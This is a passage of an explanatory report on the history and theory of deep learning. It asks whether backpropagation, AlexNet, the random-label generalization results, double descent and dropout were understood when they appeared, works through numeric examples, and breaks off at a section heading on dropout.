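# Were machine learning breakthroughs understood when they happened?

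## What does it mean to understand why a machine learning method works?

In machine learning, a program learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of the field's well-known successes, including the language models behind today's chatbots, use artificial neural networks. Engineers mostly developed the methods for building these networks by trying things and keeping what worked. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a full theory is on its way, but even it calls present understanding "primitive" and describes today's training methods as largely the products of trial and error. We can therefore ask of any breakthrough, meaning a method or finding that changed what most of the field built afterwards, whether its inventors understood it at the time and whether anyone understands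 it now. To answer, we need a basic idea of what a neural network is and some care with the word "understood".

### Networks, training and generalization

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* (Nielsen, 2015) illustrates this with a person deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. The inputs are whether the weather is good, whether a partner wants to come, and whether the festival is near public transit, each counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Their weights are 6, 2 and 2, and the person goes if the sum exceeds a threshold of 5. Good weather alone is enough, because it gives 6. In bad weather the other two inputs give at most 4, so the person stays home. If the threshold drops to 3, a willing partner and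 nearby transit are together enough even in bad weather. The procedure is the same, but changing one number in it changes the decisions, and a neural network learns through such changes.

Modern neurons give graded outputs in place of a yes or no. They add a constant, the bias (the threshold with its sign reversed), to the weighted sum and pass the total through a simple nonlinear function *f*:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

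One common choice for *f*, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. Without a nonlinear *f*, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. In *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) draw a toy network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans, with three neurons in the input layer, seven in the middle and three at the end. It has 42 weights and ten biases. Real networks have millions or even trillions of such numbers, according to Nguyen (2026) in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, but the same ideas apply to them.

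Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training starts from random values and corrects them against examples that come with the right answer. The guide is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are; a simple version squares the difference between output and right answer and averages over the examples. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight grows. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step downhill:

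new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose a network has a single weight, and its output is that weight times its input. The one training example has input 2 and right answer 6, so the ideal weight is 3. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss there is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Training a large network repeats this for all its weights at once, usually estimating the slopes from a small random batch of examples to save computation. People choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, and results can depend heavily on them.

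The goal of training is generalization, which means good performance on data the network was not trained on. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee this, because a network can fit those examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. Researchers therefore hold some data back and test on that. In the dog, bear and human case, a network that gets a third of new pictures right is doing no better than guessing, while nine out of ten is good evidence that it has learned something, though not necessarily what was intended. Nguyen cites a well-known study in which image classifiers recognized cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. The classifiers had come to depend on the background, and testing on held-out photographs with the same grassy backgrounds would not have exposed this.

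Researchers most often use ablation to find out what makes a method work. They remove or replace one ingredient, run the system again and see how much performance drops. The word comes from biology, where experimenters remove a piece of an animal's brain to learn what it did.

### Four meanings of "understood"

Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, slope and loss value at every step of training, and that training is hard to understand because the interactions are complex. Researchers can therefore know exactly what a network computes and still not know why training produced a network that works. Four kinds of knowledge may be missing, and each gives a test of whether a method is understood.

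*Expectation* means that someone foresaw the result. A baker who forgets a bowl of dough in the refrigerator overnight, and finds that the bread tastes better, has made a discovery without expecting it. Another baker might make identical bread by chilling the dough on purpose, expecting better flavor. Someone who hoped for a slight improvement and got a very large one did not fully expect the result.

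*Attribution* means identifying which ingredient of a method makes it work. Suppose a woman with a headache takes a pill, drinks a glass of water and lies down, and the headache goes away. She cannot tell which of the three helped, or whether the headache would have passed anyway. She could get a rough answer by leaving out one remedy at a time over many headaches, much as researchers remove one component of a method at a time in an ablation study.

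The *mechanism* is the reason that ingredient works. For example, a balloon expands when heated. A few trials establish that the heat is responsible, which settles attribution. The mechanism is that the molecules inside move faster and strike the rubber with more force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* uses this example to distinguish citing the cause of an event from describing the inner workings that produce it.

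*Prediction* is the test of whether a theory gives new results in advance. A cook who knows that heat has to travel inward from the surface of a cake can predict that a cake twice as thick will need more than twice as long in the oven. The result has to be new, because reproducing the measurements a rule was derived from does not test the rule.

### Why the four come apart

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but doesn't cause it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also gives the example of a flagpole, whose height can be calculated from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, though neither explains why the pole is that tall. Scaling laws are a similar case in machine learning. They are formulas fitted to data that give a network's loss as a function of its size, the amount of training data or the computing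 power used to train it. Nguyen says they hold across many orders of magnitude, but still treats predictability and explainability as separate requirements.

Understanding why a model predicts accurately matters most when conditions change. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes three possible sources of a model's accurate prediction: a real causal structure, a stable but unexplained correlation, or an accidental regularity in the training data. The three are indistinguishable on familiar cases. A barometer stops forecasting the weather in a pressurized aircraft cabin, and only someone who knows what links air pressure to storms could have predicted this.

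We can also attribute an effect to a cause without knowing the mechanism. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, smoking explains lung cancer even for a person who cannot describe any step between the smoke and the tumor, and that knowledge is a good reason to quit. Critics have often called deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) alchemy, but Nguyen observes that medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete accounts of the mechanisms they study, and nobody calls them that.

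We can also understand each part of a system without understanding the whole. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean we can start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Reconstruction is easy in some cases. The weight of a sandpile, for example, is the total weight of its grains, however they are arranged. But the workings of a mantle clock depend on how its parts fit together. A neural network is much more like the clock, and is harder to understand because no one arranged its parts. Anyone who has followed the cheese festival example knows nearly everything about a single neuron, but this gives them almost no idea of what several million neurons will do after training.

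People can even expect the right result for the wrong reason. Those who believed that foul air from swamps caused malaria expected to stay healthier on high ground, and they often did, because there were fewer mosquitoes there. The foul-air theory led to good advice and correct forecasts for centuries. Moving uphill could never have refuted it, because malaria should be rarer there under either explanation. Using a mosquito net can distinguish the two explanations, because the net lets air through but keeps insects out.

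### Explanations proposed and explanations tested

Machine learning papers often explain why a method works without testing the explanation. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that papers present speculation as explanation, and that readers then accept it as authoritative because it appears in a scientific paper by presumed experts. Their leading example is the first explanation of batch normalization, a training technique from 2015, which a later paper repeated as well-known fact. They also criticize their own work. Steinhardt had written that data with many dimensions gives an attacker more room to fool a system, without running any experiment to measure the effect of dimension. They don't object to speculation that is labeled as such, and they praise the 2014 paper on dropout, another training technique, for confining its looser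 ideas to a section headed "Motivation".

Their second complaint concerns how papers attribute their gains. A series of papers had reported better language models and credited the gains to elaborate new network designs. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned the competing designs with equal care and found that the gains had come from better-tuned hyperparameters. The best results in their comparison came from the long short-term memory network, a design hardly modified since 1997. The earlier researchers had reasons for their designs, which may have been sensible, but they had not made a fair comparison.

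Mathematics does not protect against this. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, included a theorem that the method converges when the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), which a neural network's loss is not. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. Adam still trained networks as well as before, so the theorem did not explain why it worked. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on their explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. Many theorems offered as explanations would fail this test.

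Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. If two components do the same job, removing them one at a time can suggest that neither matters. Removing a component can also make a method fail even if that component isn't the source of its performance, just as a car stops without spark plugs although its power comes from the fuel.

Lipton and Steinhardt deliberately picked examples from established researchers, themselves included, and admit to speculating when they write that the bad habits are spreading. Their cases show that the habits exist and mislead people, but not how common they are. Readers of their drafts also raised a reasonable objection, that a fast and untidy literature may make quicker progress than a careful one. The breakthrough paper on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, combined several techniques without ablations,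 and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary. Yet the results were so strong, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting might have done the field more harm than good. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this as a valid consideration and answer that in many cases the remedy is a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. They seem right about that, but the objection is about when to publish, and even if it is reasonable to release a method early, that doesn't mean anyone understands it.

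Nguyen adds a reason to test explanations against rivals. Networks are so complex that several plausible explanations can fit the same behavior, and researchers propose many of them after seeing the result, so fitting the known facts is weak evidence for any one explanation. An explanation becomes credible when it correctly predicts the result of an experiment and a competing explanation does not.

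### Judging a breakthrough

The original explanation of a breakthrough is the reason its inventors gave in the paper that introduced it. Almost every such paper gives one, so the tests for understanding must require more than a stated reason. Otherwise, almost every breakthrough would count as understood.

| Test | Question | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Did anyone foresee the result? | Statements or plans from before the experiment show people looking for a gain of about this kind and size |
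| Attribution | Which ingredient caused it? | Ablations or fair comparisons single out the ingredient, and the finding holds up when others repeat them |
| Mechanism | Why does that ingredient work? | An explanation survived an experiment that a rival explanation could have won |
| Prediction | Does a theory give new results in advance? | Someone derived a result from the theory first and measured it afterwards |

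This report applies each test twice, as of publication and as of 2026. The verdict at publication uses only evidence that existed then. An inventor whose untested guess later proved correct gets credit for a good guess, but the understanding dates from when the guess was tested. The verdict on expectation is the only one that cannot improve with time, because later work may clarify what people foresaw but cannot change it. The verdicts on attribution, mechanism and prediction can improve or worsen, since a better explanation may replace one that looked secure for years.

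Explanations often pass only partially, so any count of how often they arrived in time depends on how one scores partial passes. In an example from Simon and colleagues, engineers use a theory of very wide networks to scale the learning rate as a network widens. They can then tune a small network, which takes less compute, and carry the setting over to a large one. This works in practice, so the theory clearly passes on prediction. It earns only a partial pass on mechanism, because the mathematics describes the limit of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues concede that it does not fully account for the success at the widths people use.

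## Did anyone know why backpropagation worked when it returned in 1986?

When three researchers made backpropagation famous in 1986, people understood how it worked as a calculation, but nobody could explain why training with it so often succeeded. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss for every weight in a network, and gradient descent uses those slopes to adjust the weights. Even when the slopes are correct, using them to reduce the loss isn't guaranteed to produce a useful network. Interest in neural networks faded during the 1990s and has lasted since its revival in 2012. Backpropagation hardly changed in that time, and it still trains nearly every neural network.

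### The calculation

An example network has one input, two ReLU neurons called A and B, and one output that adds up what it receives. A and B form a hidden layer, which sits between the input and the output. The weights from the input to A and B are 1 and 0.5, and the weights from A and B to the output are 1 and 3. The input is 2 and the right answer is 3.

The forward pass runs the network. A gives 1 × 2 = 2, B gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The loss is (5 − 3)² = 4. The backward pass then starts from the loss and works toward the input:

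1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, so a tiny rise in the output raises the loss by four times as much.
2. A weight into the output matters in proportion to the value it multiplies. The slopes for these two weights are 4 × 2 = 8 and 4 × 1 = 4.
3. A hidden neuron matters in proportion to the weight that carries its value onward. The slope is 4 × 1 = 4 for A and 4 × 3 = 12 for B.
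4. Each weight into a hidden neuron multiplies the input, which is 2. The slopes for these weights are 4 × 2 = 8 and 12 × 2 = 24.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights into A and B become 0.92 and 0.26, and the weights out of them become 0.92 and 2.96. The network then outputs about 3.23, and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.05.

Anyone can check a slope by changing a weight slightly. Raising the weight into B from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the loss from 4 to about 4.24, so the slope is about 24. Finding every slope this way would take a separate forward pass for each weight. Backpropagation finds them all in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as one forward pass, because it calculates the slope for each neuron once and reuses it for everything that feeds into that neuron. For a network with 60 million weights, one forward pass and one backward pass replace 60 million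 forward passes.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, and several people had found it before 1986. Control engineers worked out the essentials in the early 1960s. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient version in a 1970 master's thesis that did not mention neural networks, according to Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Paul Werbos discussed neural networks briefly in a 1974 dissertation and published an application to them in 1981. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that David Parker reinvented the method in 1985. Geoffrey Hinton, whom many people credit with the method, agreed in a 2018 interview that others had found it earlier, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

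### What the 1986 paper claimed

The breakthrough was a demonstration of backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) published in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a short letter in *Nature*. Earlier learning rules could adjust a single layer of weights. The open problem was what hidden neurons should do, since training examples specify only the inputs and the right answers. Rumelhart and his coauthors claimed that backpropagation makes hidden neurons "come to represent important features of the task domain".

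In one of their tests, a network had to decide whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input provides any evidence about this, so a network without hidden neurons cannot do it. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows, the network had found a solution with two hidden neurons. The weights on the left half mirrored those on the right with opposite signs, so symmetrical rows cancelled to zero. Within each half, the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no other row cancelled.

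Another test used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, such as who is whose aunt, and it got the remaining four right. Some of its hidden neurons had come to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the input identified each person only by a separate unit. The researchers attributed the correct answers to these features, which was reasonable, but four held-out facts were too few to test the explanation well.

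They acknowledged that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum of a neural network's loss, where every small step leads uphill even though a much lower point exists elsewhere. In their experience this very rarely did much harm, and only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They suggested that extra connections add dimensions, which provide paths around the barriers. Similarly, a ball stuck in a dip on a narrow track may be able to roll around the hump if the track widens into a field.

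They said this from experience and ran no experiment to check it. By the four tests, the 1986 paper does well on attribution, because a proof already existed that the symmetry task needs hidden neurons. It also passes on expectation, though only on its own small problems, since Rumelhart and colleagues were looking for a rule that would build useful internal features. It passes only in part on mechanism. The researchers knew exactly how to compute the slopes, but they could only guess why following them worked, and they had almost no explanation for why large networks would do well on new data. They could not predict a network's performance in advance, although their remark about extra connections implied that bigger networks would get stuck less often.

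### What theory added by 1995

In 1989 several mathematicians, including George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and his coauthors, proved versions of what is now called the universal approximation theorem. They showed that a network with enough neurons in a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem encouraged people to use neural networks because it removed the worry that some problems were out of reach. But it doesn't give a practical number of neurons, show that gradient descent will find the right weights, or show that a network that fits its training examples will be right on other inputs.

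In practice, extra hidden layers often failed to help. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, explained why in his 1991 diploma thesis. At every layer, the backward pass multiplies the slope by a weight and by the steepness of the neuron's function. Networks of that era mostly used an S-shaped function whose steepness never exceeds a quarter. If the weights are around 1, ten layers shrink the slope by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the earliest layers barely learn. Large weights can cause the opposite problem, slopes that grow out of control.

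In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi proved a related result for recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same weights at every step. If such a network stores information in a way that resists noise, the gradients, or slopes, that connect its present error to the distant past shrink exponentially. Better tuning could not remove this conflict between storing information reliably and learning from the distant past. Of everything known about backpropagation in the 1990s, this diagnosis of vanishing gradients comes closest to passing all the tests, because it followed from the mathematics and predicted which networks would fail. It did not explain why other networks learned. The diagnosis also led to the long short-term memory network, which a later section covers.

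Theorists who looked at generalization were mostly pessimistic. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued from statistics that the feedforward networks of the day were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems. Very flexible models react too strongly to the particular examples they happen to see. Peter Bartlett gave a more hopeful result a few years later, by proving that for some networks the size of the weights matters more than their number. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman, writing about his experience as a conference referee, listed four matters on which he had heard conflicting stories. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) quote the list in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*:

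- why networks with a great many parameters (weights and biases) do not overfit
- how many parameters such a network effectively has
- why backpropagation does not end up in a poor local minimum
- when to stop training

### A remedy that came and went

Neural networks had some commercial success in the 1990s, notably in reading handwritten checks, but most researchers moved on to methods with better theory. The revival began in 2006, when Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh introduced unsupervised pre-training. They first trained a deep network one layer at a time on unlabeled data, so that each layer learned the patterns in the output of the layer below, and then adjusted the whole network together. Their network misread 1.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 1.4% for the best other method in their comparison.

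Pre-training came with a proof that, under idealized conditions, each added layer could improve a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the training data. The proof did not cover how accurately the finished network would classify anything. Most people took away a simpler explanation, which Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov stated the same year: in deep networks of the kind they studied, gradient descent works well only if the weights start close to a good solution. Pre-training supposedly supplied that starting point.

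In 2010, Dumitru Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tested whether pre-training helped only by letting gradient descent reach a lower training loss. Pre-trained networks did better on new data even when they did no better on the training data, so the researchers concluded that pre-training mostly steered networks toward solutions that generalize. A year later, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that networks of ReLU neurons reached their best results without pre-training if labeled examples were plentiful. A ReLU has a steepness of 1 for any positive total input, so it removes the factor of a quarter that Hochreiter had identified.

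Pre-training on unlabeled images soon dropped out of use for recognition tasks, though training on unlabeled text later became central to language models. The field had treated pre-training as necessary for deep networks when it was one of several ways around a difficulty. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton showed on a large scale that it was dispensable, without expecting to. They left it out to simplify their experiments, "even though we expect that it will help".

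### AlexNet

That network, now called AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The competition used a 1,000-category subset of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group assembled. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right answer 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

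AlexNet's design differed little from the networks that Yann LeCun had built for reading digits in the 1990s. Those had about 60,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had 60 million. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics processors made for video games, with about 1.2 million labeled images. Understanding AI points out that LeCun had neither the chips nor the images for this in the early 1990s. This is a strong argument that data and computing power were important, but it rests on a historical comparison rather than an ablation.

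The AlexNet paper measured the effects of several other ingredients separately. ReLU neurons reached a given training error six times faster than the older kind in a smaller test network. Removing any of the middle layers cut accuracy by about two percentage points, so depth seemed important. A step that rescaled neighboring neurons' outputs appeared to add more than a point, but in 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found no benefit from it in their own ImageNet networks. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, working with a close copy of AlexNet, found that removing two layers that held most of the weights hurt performance only slightly, while removing two middle layers as well hurt it severely. The paper's explanation of AlexNet's success therefore partly held up, with later work supporting the importance of data, computing power, ReLU neurons and depth.

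Krizhevsky and his coauthors correctly predicted at the end of their paper's introduction that faster processors and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. Most of their audience had not expected this. Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher and self-described skeptic, recalled in Communications of the ACM that people at the 2012 workshop asked what guaranteed that the minima would be good. Other groups replicated the success within a year or two, but Malik wrote that researchers still had no convincing proof and would "leave it to the theoreticians to find an explanation".

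### Random labels

AlexNet had about 50 weights for every training image, and its designers worried about overfitting. They used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training (a later section covers it), and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Measures against overfitting are called regularization, and they also include weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. A natural explanation for the network's success was that regularization had limited overfitting.

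This rested on a well-developed theory, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A network's model class is the set of all functions it can represent. If the class is too limited to fit arbitrary data, then a good fit to the training examples is evidence of a real pattern, and a theorem guarantees that performance on new data will probably be similar. If the class can fit anything, a good fit is no longer evidence of a real pattern, and the guarantee disappears.

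Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether practical networks were limited in this way. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 for training, and replaced every label with a random one. The labels no longer had any relation to the photographs, so a network could succeed only by memorizing them. They then trained standard networks with unchanged settings.

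| Network with 1.6 million weights | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, with regularization | 100% | 89% |
| True labels, no regularization | 100% | 86% |
| Random labels, no regularization | 100% | 10% |

The network memorized the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. With 1.2 million random labels on ImageNet, a larger network reached 95% accuracy on the training images, as the same researchers report in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021). They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2*n* + *d* weights can, in principle, fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* inputs each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the networks they trained had.

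These results showed that the model class was not limited, so the classical guarantee did not apply. Regularization helped by a few points, but networks generalized well without it. Both experiments used the same images, network and training procedure, and only the labels differed, yet generalization went from good to nonexistent. A complete explanation therefore has to involve the data as well as the network and its training procedure.

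Zhang and colleagues also tested a possible explanation of their own, that models with small weights generalize well. In a linear model (one without hidden layers) that has more weights than examples, many settings fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero picks the one with the smallest weights. But when they compared two such models on handwritten digits, the one with the larger weights made half as many errors. They concluded that small weights were only "a very small piece" of the story. Few people in this history tested their own explanations so directly.

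### Double descent

In the textbook account of overfitting, a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows. The error falls while the model captures more of the real pattern, then rises as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error can fall again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, once the model grows past the size at which it can just fit every training example. They called this double descent and found it in neural networks and several other methods.

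A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer is always the sum of two inputs. One training example has inputs 1 and 1 and answer 2. Another has inputs 1 and 1.01, so its answer should be 2.01, but somebody wrote down 2.1. A model with two weights can fit both examples only if the weights are −8 and 10. Given new inputs 1 and 0, it answers −8 instead of 1.

Now suppose we add a third, irrelevant input that happens to be 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. Infinitely many sets of three weights fit both examples, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest, roughly 1, 1 and 0.09. The third weight absorbs the recording error, leaving the other two almost exactly right. The larger model still fits the mistake perfectly, but the mistake does far less damage. The damage is worst when a model has barely enough weights to fit its data, because only one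 set of weights then fits.

Sterkenburg and colleagues note that researchers had seen such curves decades earlier, but that the field took little notice. Making a model larger does not always make a perfect fit to the training data harmless. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting, where predictions stay good almost everywhere, from tempered overfitting, which clearly hurts predictions, and catastrophic overfitting, which ruins them and appears at the peak between the two descents.

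### Breiman's questions in 2026

Theory has advanced furthest on local minima. The 1986 remark about extra connections was a good guess that took theory about thirty years to support. Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent drives the training loss of a sufficiently wide two-layer network to zero, though such proofs assume widths far beyond practical ones. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects loss landscape and generalization* (2018) gives conditions, in terms of a network's effective number of parameters, under which it cannot get stuck in a bad minimum. Bad starting weights can reduce that number to one, and then the network can easily get stuck however large it is. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, had likewise constructed datasets and starting points that trap a network.

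Practitioners still decide when to stop training much as they did in 1995, by watching the error on held-out data. Theory has mostly made this advice less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that stopping early could help on ImageNet but saw no benefit on CIFAR-10. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues later found that the error on new data sometimes rises and then falls again as training continues, so someone who stops at the first rise may stop too soon.

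The effective number of parameters has no agreed definition. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) shows that a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how many examples it can fit, because that also depends on the training procedure and the data. Researchers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its performance. They have proposed many alternatives to the parameter count, but a 2021 commentary in Communications of the ACM reported that these correlate only weakly with generalization.

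Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, proposes counting something else, namely how far a trained model can be compressed. Theorems that are decades old bound the error on new data using this quantity:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Here *K* is the length of the compressed model in bits, *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Suppose a network fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 5,000 bits. With δ at 5%, its error on new data is at most about 19%. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories must store all of them, which takes about 166,000 bits. The bound is then above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The formula therefore separates the two cases that the classical theory could not handle, regardless of how many weights the network has.

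Wilson concludes from such results that harmless overfitting and double descent were never deep mysteries, and that textbooks had neglected the right theory. He has a good case that the facts fit mathematics available before AlexNet. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is useful only after training has produced a model that both fits the data and compresses well. It does not explain why gradient descent finds such models or why real data allow them. They also object that researchers call small weights, smoothness and compressibility all "simplicity", and that the word makes an assumption about the data sound like a principle of good method.

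Mingard and colleagues tested the first half of this with small networks that learned functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible cases and tested them on the rest. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in the unseen cases, and a learner that chose among them at random would get about half of the cases right. Networks with ordinary starting weights strongly favor simple functions. When the researchers weakened this preference by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, the networks still fit the training cases perfectly but did much worse on new ones if the true function was simple. The training algorithm was the same for both sets of networks, so it could not by itself explain the difference.

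When the true function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A built-in preference for simple functions therefore explains the lack of overfitting that Breiman asked about only if the tasks people want networks to learn are simple in the same sense. Tasks involving photographs and handwriting apparently are, but nobody has derived this from more basic principles.

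## Was dropout explained when it was introduced?

Dropout randomly switches off neurons, and AlexNet used it to reduce overfitting. Dropout's inventors offered an explanation in 2012, but their experiments gave much clearer evidence that it worked than of why it worked. The method remained standard in neural networks for most of the following decade.

### The procedure

Geoffrey Hinton and four colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). For each training example, they set the output of each hidden neuron to zero at random, with probability one half. Backpropagation then adjusted only the weights in the remaining, thinned network. The thinned networks for different examples all shared one set of weights.

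After training, the network uses all its neurons, with their outgoing weights halved. Suppose two neurons each send 4 to a neuron in the next layer. During training each of the two is dropped half the time, so the next neuron receives 0, 4, 4 or 8 with equal probability, which averages 4. With both always present it would receive 8, and halving the weights brings that back to 4. If training keeps each neuron with probability *p*, the weights are multiplied by *p* afterward. Dividing the surviving outputs by *p* during training works equally well, and the weights then need no adjustment.

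### The reasons its inventors gave

Hinton and his colleagues mainly wanted to prevent co-adaptation, in which a neuron becomes useful only alongside particular other neurons whose mistakes it corrects. Such combinations can fit the training examples very well but fail on new ones. Because dropout often removes a neuron's partners during training, the neuron has to learn something that is useful in general.

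They also saw dropout as an efficient way to average the predictions of many networks. The average prediction of several different models is usually better than any single one, but training many large networks takes a lot of computation. A network with *n* hidden neurons contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, more than a million for *n* = 20. Dropout trains them all together, and halving the weights after training approximates the average of their predictions.

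The third reason was an analogy with sexual reproduction, which the same five researchers explained in a longer paper, *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014). Sex breaks up sets of genes that work well together, which ought to harm the offspring, yet most complex organisms reproduce this way. One theory is that evolution favors genes that work well with many random partners. The researchers added that ten conspiracies of five people each would probably cause more havoc than one that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly. Neither analogy is evidence about neural networks, and the paper kept both to the "Motivation" section that Lipton and Steinhardt praised.

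Hinton later recalled that the idea came from a bank that kept moving its tellers around, supposedly because employees would need to cooperate to defraud it. That recollection is weak evidence of his reasoning at the time. But switching off half a network was a deliberate choice, and the researchers were clearly trying to reduce overfitting. Dropout therefore passes the test of expectation for the kind of gain, if not for its size.

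### What the first experiments established

The best ordinary network had misclassified 160 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in a standard test. With dropout, Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 110. On ImageNet, their error rate fell from 48.6% to 42.4%. However, their ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks with dropout also had different layers from those without it, so those two comparisons did not isolate dropout's effect.

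The 2014 paper added more comparisons:

| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers in street photographs | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories of photograph) | 14.98% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 43.48% | 37.20% |
| Speech sounds, six-layer network | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Topics of news articles | 31.05% | 29.62% |

The clearest evidence that dropout itself reduced error came from training the same network on handwritten digits with several kinds of regularization, each tuned on held-out data. Weight decay gave an error of 1.62% alone and 1.25% with dropout. Capping the size of each neuron's incoming weights gave 1.35% alone and 1.05% with dropout.

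The evidence for why dropout worked was weaker. To look for co-adaptation, Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks to reproduce images of digits, one with dropout and one without, and drew the pattern of pixels that each hidden neuron detected. With dropout, the patterns looked like edges, strokes and spots, while without it, single neurons did not seem to detect anything meaningful. The researchers concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptation, and that this is "probably the main reason" for its lower errors. But the two networks reproduced new images about equally well, so the clearer patterns did not come with better generalization in this experiment.

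Later papers tested the averaging explanation better. Srivastava and colleagues ran a trained network many times with random neurons missing and averaged the predictions. They needed about 50 runs per image to match the single network with scaled-down weights. Baldi and Sadowski (2013), in *Understanding Dropout*, worked out what kind of average the scaled-down network computes. Suppose an output neuron with the older S-shaped function receives a total input of 0 or 2, equally often, depending on which neurons are missing. The thinned networks then output 0.50 and 0.88, which have an ordinary average of 0.69. The scaled-down network receives the average input, 1, and outputs 0.73, which is the geometric mean of the two outputs, rescaled so that the probabilities of yes and no add up to one. Deeper scaled-down networks only approximate this rescaled mean.

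Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, tested whether the scaled-down network approximates the average of all the thinned networks. They used ReLU networks with 20 hidden neurons, small enough to run all 2²⁰ thinned versions, and found that the exact average and the scaled-down network had about the same error. They then trained 360 thinned networks on handwritten digits without sharing weights between them. The average of these networks had an error of 1.66%, against 1.06% for one network trained with dropout. So averaging alone did not account for dropout's success, and sharing weights seemed to matter too. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the 360 networks used settings tuned for dropout, and dropout draws on far more than 360 thinned networks.

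### Dropout as a penalty on weights

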